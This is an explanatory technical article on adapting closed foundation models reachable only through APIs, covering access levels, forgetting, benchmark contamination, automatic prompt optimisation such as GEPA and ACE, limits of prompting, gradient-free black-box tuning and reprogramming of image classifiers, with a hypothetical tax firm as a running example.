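# Adapting foundation models through their interfaces, without access to weights or training data

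## What does it mean to adapt a model you can only reach through an interface?

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains once, on a very broad body of text or images, and that other people then put to many uses. Adapting it means changing how it behaves on a particular use after that training. People used to do this by further training a copy of the model, but many of the strongest models are no longer distributed as copies. The provider, the company that trained the model, keeps it on its own servers or those of a few hosts. Customers reach it through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. Such a model is called closed, unlike an open-weight model, which anyone may download and alter.

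The arrangement took its present shape in June 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced a "text in, text out" interface to models of its GPT-3 family. A customer sent text and got back a continuation, and could "program" the model by including a few examples of the wanted behaviour in the request. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models. The sales paid for research, few organisations could afford to run models of that size, and the company could cut off a customer who misused the service but could not recall a published model. From the start, OpenAI also offered to train the model on a customer's own examples.

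Two years later Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, named the setting and asked whether a customer could tune a model numerically just by querying it. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, treated it as a separate paradigm and examined how it affects accessibility, replicability, reliability and trust. Nakajima, Kim and colleagues, in *A Survey for LLM Tuning Methods*, searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found that the number with both "tuning" and "black" in their titles rose steeply between 2022 and 2023.

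For example, a hypothetical tax firm might use a closed model to draft letters to clients. A new rule has lowered the limit on a deduction from 5,000 to 3,000, but the provider finished training the model before the change, so it still writes 5,000. The partners also want the letters to follow the house style, which is brief and puts the relevant statute in the first paragraph, and they want to pay less for using the model.

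### Weights, tokens and gradients

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside it are the weights, often many billions of numbers, which determine how it behaves. Training sets them by running the model over the training data and adjusting the numbers until its predictions fit. When the model writes, it computes from its weights and the text so far a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities p:

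pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the firm's draft has reached "the ceiling on this deduction is", and the only possible next tokens are "5,000" and "3,000". If their logits are 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training measures the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. Here the correct token is "3,000", so the loss is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. To reduce it, the trainer needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The trainer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this over a set of new examples.

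The trouble with doing this from outside shows up when one writes the gradient for a single weight w in two factors:

∂L/∂w = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∂zᵢ/∂w

Here L is the loss, and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The factor in brackets depends only on the model's output. If the interface returned probabilities, the firm could calculate this factor as 0.88 for the old figure and −0.88 for the new one. The other factor is how much each logit changes with each weight. Computing it exactly means working backwards through all the model's layers, which requires the weights and every intermediate result. An ordinary API returns neither. Even if the firm had the gradient, it could not update the weights on the provider's servers.

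LoRA has the same limitation. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, which needs far less computing power than full fine-tuning, but the training signal still has to pass back through the original model. *BBOX-ADAPTER* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) rules out all such methods for closed models for this reason. That leaves customers with trial and error, in which they vary the input and keep whatever scores best.

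### How much the interface lets through

Interfaces differ in what they accept and return. The usual scale of access comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) work it out in detail for outside auditors of AI systems. A customer is in much the same position as an auditor, usually near the bottom of the scale. In the table, an input embedding is the list of numbers into which a model converts each token before doing anything else with it.

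| Access | What the user sends | What comes back | What the user can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text or images | Finished answers | How the model behaves on the inputs tried, and which of several requests works best |
| Grey-box, with token probabilities | Text or images | Answers, plus probabilities for some or all candidate tokens | How near the model came to a different answer, and whether a small change of input helped |
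| Grey-box, with input embeddings | Lists of numbers in place of words | Answers, often with logits | Whether inputs that match no actual words work better than words |
| White-box | Any input, and changes to the weights | Weights, intermediate results, logits, gradients | The exact effect of each weight on the loss, which makes fine-tuning possible |
| Training records, separate from the levels above | A request to the developer | Data, code, documentation | What the model trained on |

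Researchers disagree about which interfaces count as black-box and which as grey-box. The method of Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) assumes an API that accepts numerical vectors placed in front of the text and returns logits, and they called this API a black box. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues later classified the method as grey-box, along with four others that read token probabilities (kNN-Adapter, CombLM, IPA and proxy-tuning), although the kNN-Adapter and CombLM papers both have "black-box" in their titles. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image classifiers, describes an API that returns the full list of class probabilities as a "strict black-box setting" and counts access as grey-box only if it includes the model's internal features.

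Even a single model can be classed as both grey-box and black-box. Nakajima and colleagues count GPT-3.5 as grey-box because OpenAI disclosed log probabilities for it. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues count it as black-box because the interface gave only the five most likely tokens at each position and because, in October 2023, OpenAI had retired an option that returned probabilities for text the user supplied. Fine-tuning services are also hard to place on this scale. Charnock and colleagues list training on custom data under grey-box access. Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning only at higher levels, starting with "de facto white-box" access, which lets a user run any process on the model but not copy its weights.

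For the tax firm, the label matters less than whether the interface provides the signal a method needs, and that signal may later be withdrawn. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a customer reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting them for the top 20 candidates from one model, but the same request failed on a smaller model in the same family. These are only individual complaints, but they are a reason to prefer the stricter usage, in which black-box access means access only to finished answers, because a method that needs only those answers still works when log probabilities are unavailable.

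### What goes missing with the training data

Access to a model's weights does not guarantee access to its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even an auditor with white-box access typically cannot see the training data, and the same is true for users of many open-weight models. A customer of a closed model has neither, and lacking the data causes problems separate from those caused by lacking the weights.

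One problem is forgetting. Training on new examples changes weights that older abilities also depend on, so those abilities decay. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples in with the new ones. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) ranks replay as the most effective remedy but notes that the original data are rarely available. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Kotha and Liang found that replaying generic data also improved results on the new task, with up to 2.06 times the data efficiency in one setting. Developers who build on a fully open model can replay its original data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super and trained partly on Nemotron's published post-training data.

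Substitutes can partly make up for missing training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. They then added a penalty to the loss for any change in the model's predictions on replayed text, which removed nearly all of the forgetting. Replay normally uses the model's original training data, but Llama's are not public, so they tried two substitutes, the public data of another model and text that Llama produced when given only the marker that opens a document. With the penalty, the two worked equally well. Ordinary training on the other model's data, without the penalty, caused more forgetting than no replay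 at all.

The models in these experiments were small, and the penalty requires control over the loss, which a customer of a closed model does not have. If the tax firm pays the provider to train on its old letters, it cannot replay the original data. It could add some of the model's own earlier answers to the training file, a rough version of what Marek and colleagues did, but their results do not show that this would work through a provider's service. Training a light add-on such as LoRA may not prevent forgetting either. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that LoRA reduces forgetting but learns the new task somewhat less well, whereas Marek and colleagues, using a model of 205 million parameters, found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. The firm would have to test the trained model on its other work to see whether performance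 had dropped.

Public test questions can leak into a model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a case from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. When asked to solve one problem, the public model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then wrote out the next ones in the order of the test set. Two other public models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, leaked 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval, counting only cases where the complete question and its reference answer matched.

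Checks of this kind can prove leakage but cannot rule it out. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that detection needs either the training corpus, which is impossible to get for a closed model, or a fragile assumption about how models memorise. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) evaluated several statistical tests. One worked even on sets as small as a typical benchmark, provided the auditor had closely comparable questions that were certainly not in the model's training data, but on industry models the signals were less stable and harder to interpret. Providers face the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for a coding test it had itself published, calling it increasingly contaminated. So the tax firm should put little weight on a model's score in a public tax examination.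 A few dozen questions from its own unpublished cases would be better evidence.

Finally, the firm loses the ability to remove something the model has learned. Removing an item cleanly means deleting it from the training data and training again, which requires the whole corpus and enough computing to retrain the model. Machine unlearning approximates this with less computing. It alters an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a "forget set", a list of the records or facts to erase. The firm can do neither. It can instruct the model to disregard the 5,000 ceiling, and the model may comply every time, but whatever training left in the weights about the old rule will remain.

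### Changing the model and changing the system around it

The letter that a client of the firm receives comes from a system made up of the model, the standing instructions, any documents that the software looks up and adds to the request, and any checks run on the draft. A customer who cannot change the model's weights can still change every other part of that system.

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, sort 48 techniques partly by what each one changes. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights. Instructions, examples and looked-up documents change its input but not its weights. Distillation trains a new model to reproduce the original's outputs and leaves the original unchanged. The taxonomy separately records how long a change lasts, which can vary even when two techniques change the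 same thing. An instruction typed into one conversation ends with it, but the same instruction saved in the product's configuration stays in force until somebody edits it. For the client, a change outside the weights can therefore last as long as a change to them. The taxonomy excludes output filters and post-processing rules, though the paper grants that regulators may care about them. That exclusion is awkward for a customer with a closed model, since a rule that blocks any letter containing the old ceiling may be the easiest repair available.

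Four routes are open to such a customer:

- Change the input, by rewriting the instructions, adding examples or supplying current documents.
- Change the output, by checking, choosing among or correcting the answers, sometimes with a small model the customer owns.
- Have the provider train the model on the customer's examples, where the provider sells that service.
- Train another model on the closed model's answers and use that one instead.

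The firm's three wishes suit different methods. The new ceiling is a single fact that may change again next year, so it belongs in the request or in a document the software looks up. House style is easier to show than to put into rules, and the firm can use its years of letters as examples, either a few at a time in the request or all at once in a training file, if its clients' confidentiality allows the upload. Both fixes can conflict with the third wish, to lower costs, because providers generally charge by the token and every added rule or sample letter makes each request longer. A small model trained on the large one's letters would cost less to run, but if the firm collects those letters before correcting the ceiling, the small model will also learn to write the old figure of 5,000.

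## How far can better prompts take a fixed model?

A customer who cannot change a model's weights can still change its logits by changing the prompt, the text sent to the model. Suppose the tax firm's model has written the greeting of a letter and must choose the next word. If the prompt contains only the request, the logits for "Thank" and "Under" might be 2 and 0, so the model chooses "Thank" 88% of the time. If the firm adds three of its old letters, each opening with "Under section", the logits might become 0 and 2, which reverses the odds. Researchers use the term in-context learning for changing a model's behaviour through instructions or examples in the prompt, without changing its weights.

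It is hard to tell in advance which prompt will work. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which neutral changes in wording, or reordering the same examples, caused large swings in performance. The practical answer is to test many prompts and measure the results, which a program can do.

### Searching for a prompt automatically

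In automatic prompt optimisation, a program repeatedly proposes a prompt, runs the model with it on some examples, scores the answers and uses the results to propose a better prompt. This method needs only the model's finished answers, so it works even with strict black-box access.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues had a language model write candidate instructions and kept those that scored best. Their method, APE, did about as well as or better than human-written instructions on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, which gives the prompt-writing model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. However, a score of 0.6 doesn't show what went wrong.

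*GEPA*, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), gives the model that proposes new prompts the current prompt and a full record of a few attempts. The record includes the reasoning, any tool use, the score, and the scorer's comments, such as an error message or a list of failed requirements. The model writes an explanation of what caused the failures and rewrites the prompt. GEPA then tests the new prompt on the same few examples, three in the published experiments. If the score improves, GEPA also runs the prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

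GEPA can start its next round from a prompt other than the one with the best average score. For each validation example, it records which prompts in the pool score highest. A prompt that leads on at least one example stays eligible, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. GEPA picks at random from the eligible prompts, called the Pareto front, favouring those that lead on more examples. This helps the search avoid getting stuck, which tends to happen when it always refines the current best prompt. On four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with the Pareto front and 6.1 points when they always refined the current best prompt.

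### One round on the tax firm's prompt

In a hypothetical run, the firm starts with the prompt "Write a letter answering the client's question" and checks that each letter has the statute in its first paragraph, is at most 250 words long, and gives the right advice. It sets aside 20 past cases for validation and 40 more that the search will never use.

The program draws three other cases and runs the prompt on them. The letters pass four of nine checks. The scorer reports that two letters name the statute only near the end and that all three run past 400 words. The proposing model adds three rules to the prompt: name the governing statute in the first sentence, stay under 250 words, and do not repeat the client's question. The new letters for the same cases pass eight of nine checks, so the program tests the new prompt on the validation set, where the score rises from 30 of 60 checks to 45.

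The new prompt does better on 18 of the 20 validation cases. In the other two, the client asked several questions at once, and the old prompt does better because 250 words were too few to answer them properly. The old prompt therefore stays in the pool, and the next round has a one in ten chance of starting from it. A later rewrite might allow a longer letter when the client asks several questions.

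When the firm tests on the 40 cases it had set aside, the score rises from 60 of 120 checks to 81, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. The partners should rely on this figure rather than the 25-point gain on the validation set.

### What GEPA achieved

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks and two models. On Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, they compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question, scores them and adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. GPT-4.1 Mini is a closed model, so there they compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that chooses instructions and worked examples together. The scores are percentages on held-out test questions.

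| Task | Qwen3 8B, start | GRPO | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
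| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, where a run is one attempt at one example plus its scoring. GEPA's searches used between 1,839 and 7,051. The paper claims up to 35 times fewer runs, but that figure includes only the runs GEPA needed to reach its best prompt (678 on IFBench). The six GEPA searches on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total.

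GEPA's lead over reinforcement learning is less decisive than the averages suggest. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so GEPA's lead may partly reflect GRPO training that went badly. However, Agrawal and colleagues tried several GRPO settings and found a similar gap on HoVer when GRPO trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on. GRPO won on AIME. The results also include only one score per method and task, so readers can't tell how much a second search would differ. The AIME test has only 30 questions, each asked five times, and GEPA's gain on Qwen3 8B was seven more correct answers out of 150.

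*ESPO* (2026), a later paper that proposes a rival optimiser, supplies some of the missing repeat runs. It ran GEPA three times on each of seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found an average standard deviation of 1.8 points. If scores varied by a similar amount in the original experiments, the gains on HotpotQA are far too large to be due to chance, but the 1.7-point gain on IFBench with Qwen3 8B could be.

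### Keeping a playbook

Most prompt optimisers produce a single set of instructions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that for tasks with many special rules, the prompt should instead be a long playbook that grows with experience. In one case they observed, a model that rewrote its playbook from scratch at every step shrank it from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached with no playbook.

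The ACE method updates the playbook without ever rewriting all of it. One model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short numbered entries. Ordinary software then merges the entries into the playbook, removes duplicates and counts how often each entry helped or harmed. For the tax firm, one entry might be "If the client sold a property during the year, ask for the completion date before calculating".

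On AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated apps, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. GEPA reached 46.4%, and a prompt filled with worked examples reached 46.0%. ACE still reached 57.2% without the correct answers, because program crashes provided feedback. Without such feedback, ACE could make the model less accurate. On a financial labelling task, a playbook that the model built as it worked, without correct answers, lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Wrong advice in a tax letter produces no automatic feedback either, so the firm would need a person to mark the letters.

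*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also searches over the procedure that builds the playbook. It reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs, and its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

### Overfitting, length and change of model

A search that tries many prompts on a small set of examples will pick one whose score is partly due to luck. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by applying GEPA to a research assistant built on GPT-5.4. The search used 24 tasks for learning and 24 for validation, and the final test used 500 tasks on other topics. The score, which mainly measures whether citations support the claims, rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by only 0.079 on the test. Two further searches gave test gains of 0.130 and 0.112,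 so the improvement was real, but in all three searches it was smaller on the test than in validation.

Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. GEPA's standard instruction encourages this by asking the proposing model for all niche facts about the task. The list did not help even on the questions it contained, where the prompt's gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues then deleted the answers and kept the general rules, such as one claim per citation. On 100 test tasks, the rules alone recovered 57% of the gain, though the estimate is very uncertain with so few tasks. The tax firm should probably write down its own rules first and search only if they fall short. *MAGE* (2026) likewise found a fixed prompt for step-by-step mathematics that, without any search, beat every reflective optimiser in its comparison.

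A customer who tries many prompts may pick one that scored best by luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares the best prompt's gain with the gain expected by chance from the best of the same number of prompts. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best prompt's gain was 2.7 times the chance figure. In another comparison, the gain was 0.007, just below the 0.008 expected from chance.

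Scoring prompts on more examples makes the results less dependent on luck but can also make better prompts harder to find. According to *p1* (2026), optimisation works only where candidate prompts differ enough in score, and on mixed tasks such as mathematics, averaging over more questions shrinks those differences. The paper proposes searching on a few questions that distinguish good prompts from bad ones. The firm can still use a large final test, as long as it keeps the two sets of questions separate.

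A prompt that raises the overall score can also make one kind of error more common. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for checking citations. Accuracy on unseen cases, averaged over good and bad citations, rose from 70.2% to 76.1%. The share of good citations wrongly flagged fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the share of bad citations caught also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. A firm that worries more about missing bad citations than about rechecking good ones might prefer the old prompt. Even with the optimised prompt, the small model did not match frontier models using the default prompt.

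The same problem arises whenever one fixed prompt has to serve every case. A rule that helps with most letters can spoil the unusual ones, and adding exceptions makes the prompt longer. One solution is to train a small model that writes a different prompt for each kind of task. In tests by Sayana and colleagues, this method did better than GEPA on two of three reasoning tasks.

*Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones, which adds to the cost of every call. In Lumer and colleagues' experiment, the optimised system used 32% more tokens per query, partly because the new rules made it look up more material. Caching reduces the cost, because the provider stores its computation for an opening that many requests share and charges less for reusing it. With GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that 91.8% of ACE's input tokens came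 from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. The saving depends on the provider's prices and on keeping the opening unchanged between calls.

A prompt may also stop working well when the provider replaces the model. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B still gained 9.0 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. But in *Beyond the Answer*, prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than hand-written ones on both tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The firm should therefore keep its test cases and rerun them after each change of model.

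### What a prompt can and cannot make a model do

Theorists have given answers that seem to contradict each other on whether a good enough prompt could make a fixed model do anything, mainly because they make different assumptions about the prompt and the model.

A text prompt is a sequence of tokens. A soft prompt replaces the tokens' embeddings with arbitrary vectors, and prefix-tuning inserts such vectors at every layer of the model. Ordinary APIs accept only text, so they support neither method. Text prompts are also limited in number. With a vocabulary of three words, there are 27 ways to assign an answer word to each possible question word, but the three one-word prompts can select at most three of them. Soft prompts avoid this limit because they can take infinitely many values.

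Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a different limit inside the model. The models in question are transformers, in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Let aⱼ be the share of attention that a position gives to word j, and t the result, a weighted sum of what the words contribute. A prefix of length one takes a share α of the attention and contributes a fixed vector v, so that

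aⱼ′ = (1 − α) · aⱼ  and  t′ = α · v + (1 − α) · t

If a position gave 0.6 of its attention to "deduction" and 0.3 to "client", a prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 0.3 and 0.15, so "deduction" still gets twice as much as "client". The prefix pushes the result towards v but does not change the words' relative weights, as fine-tuning can. To illustrate this, Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning did not. They concluded that prompts can bring out or combine skills from training but cannot teach an entirely new one.

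The equations assume that the words reach the attention layer unchanged, which is certain only at the first layer. Deeper layers receive inputs that the prefix has altered. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured attention patterns in large language models and found that prefixes change them considerably, and more so when the prefix is long relative to the input. The paper agrees that prefix-tuning performs poorly but argues that fixed attention is not the reason.

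*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) then proved the apparent opposite, that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if given a suitable prefix. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) showed that even a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. For text, *Ask, and it shall be given* proved that there is a finite-size transformer that can carry out any computation described in its prompt. The tax firm can't expect much from these theorems, because it has a model that somebody else trained and an interface that takes words. The first two theorems need numerical prompts, and the first and third rely on a transformer designed for the proof.

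Prompts cannot fully adapt a fixed model to every task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simple case. If a model is trained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, no prompt can adapt it perfectly to a world with just two kinds of coin. Example tosses can concentrate its probability on one bias, but they cannot split that probability between exactly two. Soft prompts helped without removing the limit, and changing the weights allowed further adaptation.

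Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard. This means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so optimisers such as GEPA have to look for a good prompt instead. The paper also proves that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the answer's later parts, and that one vastly longer can leave the question with little effect on the answer.

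Their last result concerns overfitting. For prompts of at most L tokens from a vocabulary of T, tested on N examples, the gap between the success rate on those examples and the true rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(√(8L · ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ))) / √N

So the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. Taken literally, the formula is far too demanding. For a prompt of 200 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points takes about 1.9 million examples. The guarantee has to cover every possible string of tokens, including strings that happen to encode the answers, while optimisers propose only readable instructions. For judging the one prompt the firm has chosen, its 40 untouched letters are more useful than the theorem, though they give only a rough estimate.

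## How can an input be tuned numerically when no gradient is available?

Numerical search treats part of the input as a list of numbers and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss. A text prompt can't be changed in such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between "brief" and "concise". Without a gradient to show which way to move each number, the customer has to try small changes and see whether the loss falls.

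### Black-box tuning

In 2022, Sun, Shao and colleagues tuned a soft prompt of 50 vectors, placed in front of each text, without gradients. They used RoBERTa-large, an open-weight model from 2019 that fills in missing words, and treated their own copy as if they could access it only through an API. To classify a film review, they appended "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's logits for "great" and "bad".

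Each vector holds 1,024 numbers, so the prompt has 50 × 1,024 = 51,200 of them, far too many for trial and error. They therefore searched over a list z of only 500 numbers and converted it into a prompt p:

p = p₀ + A · z

Here p₀ holds the vectors of 50 random words, and A is a fixed table of random numbers with 51,200 rows and 500 columns. Changing one entry of z shifts all 51,200 prompt numbers in a fixed random pattern. The search can reach only a small fraction of the possible prompts, but an earlier result gave reason to expect good ones among them. Researchers had tuned a few hundred numbers, projected at random onto all of RoBERTa's weights, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

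To choose z, they used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard search method that needs only the loss of each candidate. It works in rounds:

1. Draw 20 candidate lists from a bell-shaped probability distribution.
2. Turn each list into a prompt, send it with all the training examples, and compute the loss from the logits that come back.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest loss, and stretch it in the directions that led to them.
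4. Adjust the overall size of the steps and draw again.

The budget was 8,000 calls, or 400 rounds of 20. Each call carried the whole training set. For the film reviews, that was 32 examples, 16 from each of two classes, so the model processed 8,000 × 32 = 256,000 reviews in total. A task with 14 topics and 224 examples needed 20,000 calls, or about 4.5 million texts. A provider that charges by the token would charge for every text processed.

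On seven language tasks, black-box tuning averaged 73.0, compared with 62.6 for a hand-written prompt and 78.9 for fine-tuning all the weights. The paper also reports an average of 83.9, above fine-tuning, but three of the tasks then started from a prompt already trained with gradients on a large public dataset of sentence pairs. On one task closely related to that dataset, starting from the trained prompt raised the score from 46.6 to 83.8. The fine-tuned model did not get this extra training.

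*BBTv2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a pre-trained prompt. It inserted adjustable vectors at all 24 layers of RoBERTa, 1.2 million numbers in total. CMA-ES set them indirectly by tuning a list of 500 numbers for each layer, one layer at a time. This works because each layer adds its result to what it received, so the layers can be treated roughly as separate problems. With 8,000 calls to the model, BBTv2 averaged 79.0, about the same as full fine-tuning at 78.9.

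These results are now mostly of historical interest, since anyone can download a model of RoBERTa's size and fine-tune it. The tax firm also can't use either method on the model that writes its letters, because ordinary text APIs don't accept soft prompts, and BBTv2 would also have to insert them at every layer.

### Estimating a gradient from two queries

Images suit numerical search better because pixels are already numbers, and an ordinary image API accepts any values for them. Suppose the tax firm also uses a closed image model to sort photographs of clients' paperwork, and can adjust each photograph's brightness x₁ and contrast x₂ before sending it. The loss is f(x) = (x₁ − 3)² + (x₂ − 1)², but the firm does not know this formula. It can only try settings and observe the loss, which is 5 at its starting point, (1, 0).

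The two-point estimate of the gradient is

g ≈ (f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)) / (2μ) · u

where u is a random direction and μ a small step. The firm sets μ to 0.1 and chooses each entry of u as +1 or −1 at random. Apart from reversed signs, which give the same estimates, there are only two possible directions:

| Direction u | f(x + 0.1u) | f(x − 0.1u) | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4.42 | 5.62 | (−6, −6) |
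| (1, −1) | 4.82 | 5.22 | (−2, 2) |

The true gradient is (−4, −2), the average of the two estimates. Moving against either estimate by a tenth of its size reduces the firm's loss, even though each estimate is inaccurate on its own and the one from (1, −1) has the wrong sign for contrast. The loss falls from 5 to 4.68 with that estimate and to 2.12 with the other.

The trouble comes with more adjustable values. Each pair of queries measures only one thing, the slope along u, while the gradient has as many unknown entries as there are values to adjust. With d values and random directions of this kind, the expected squared error after averaging q estimates is

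(d − 1) · ‖g‖² / q

where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. Bringing the typical error down to the size of the gradient itself therefore takes d − 1 pairs of queries. That means two queries for brightness and contrast, 998 for the 500 numbers in black-box tuning, and 102,398 for the full soft prompt of 51,200. All of those queries pay for a single step. In practice, people take many small steps on poor estimates and let the errors partly cancel, but more values require smaller steps, so the total still grows.

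The estimate also needs the service to return scores, because a small change in brightness will rarely change the answer from "receipt" to "invoice". If the service returns only the label, both queries usually give the same loss and the estimated slope is zero. Sun, Shao and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced the logit-based loss with accuracy, which gave the search too little information and worked clearly worse.

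### Reprogramming an image classifier

Model reprogramming reuses a classifier for a task it was never trained on by changing only its input and how the user interprets its output. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) did this without gradients in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, using a method called black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR). One task was to detect autism from diagrams of correlations between brain regions, using classifiers trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object.

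Each diagram, 200 pixels square, sat in the middle of an image 299 pixels square. The adjustable values are the colours of the 49,401 pixels in the border. BAR learns one border and uses it for every diagram. For the output, the user assigns several of the old labels to each new one. For example, if "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" stand for autism, their average score becomes the score for autism.

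BAR estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at the current border with the loss at q randomly altered borders. The total number of queries is steps × images per step × (q + 1), so 1,000 steps with 20 images per step and q = 10 would take 220,000. Tsai and colleagues reported better accuracy than fine-tuning on three medical tasks with little data. They also reprogrammed two commercial services, Clarifai and Microsoft Custom Vision, for the autism task at a total cost of under $24.

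*BlackVIP* (2023) replaced the shared border with a small network that produces a different pattern for each image. The search adjusts the network's weights, about 9,000 in a later test, and their number does not have to grow with the image. BlackVIP uses the two-point estimate and steadies it with momentum, a running average of past estimates. It takes each new measurement where the momentum is about to carry the weights, so that the result can correct the direction of the update. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (2024), a longer account of the method, explains that BlackVIP makes this correction because estimates from two queries are very noisy and the large steps usual in this kind of training make the noise worse.

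### Moving the work to a local model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, avoid estimating gradients through the service at all. Their method, AReS, has three steps:

1. Send each training image to the closed model once and record the probabilities it returns.
2. Take a freely available image encoder, a network that turns images into lists of features, and train one new layer on top of it to reproduce those probabilities.
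3. Learn a border for the images by ordinary training with exact gradients, using the local model and the correct labels.

After that, the local model does all the classifying, so AReS replaces the closed model rather than adapting it. The middle step closely resembles distillation, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues call it priming because it only prepares the local model for the border. The closed model's labels need not match those of the new task.

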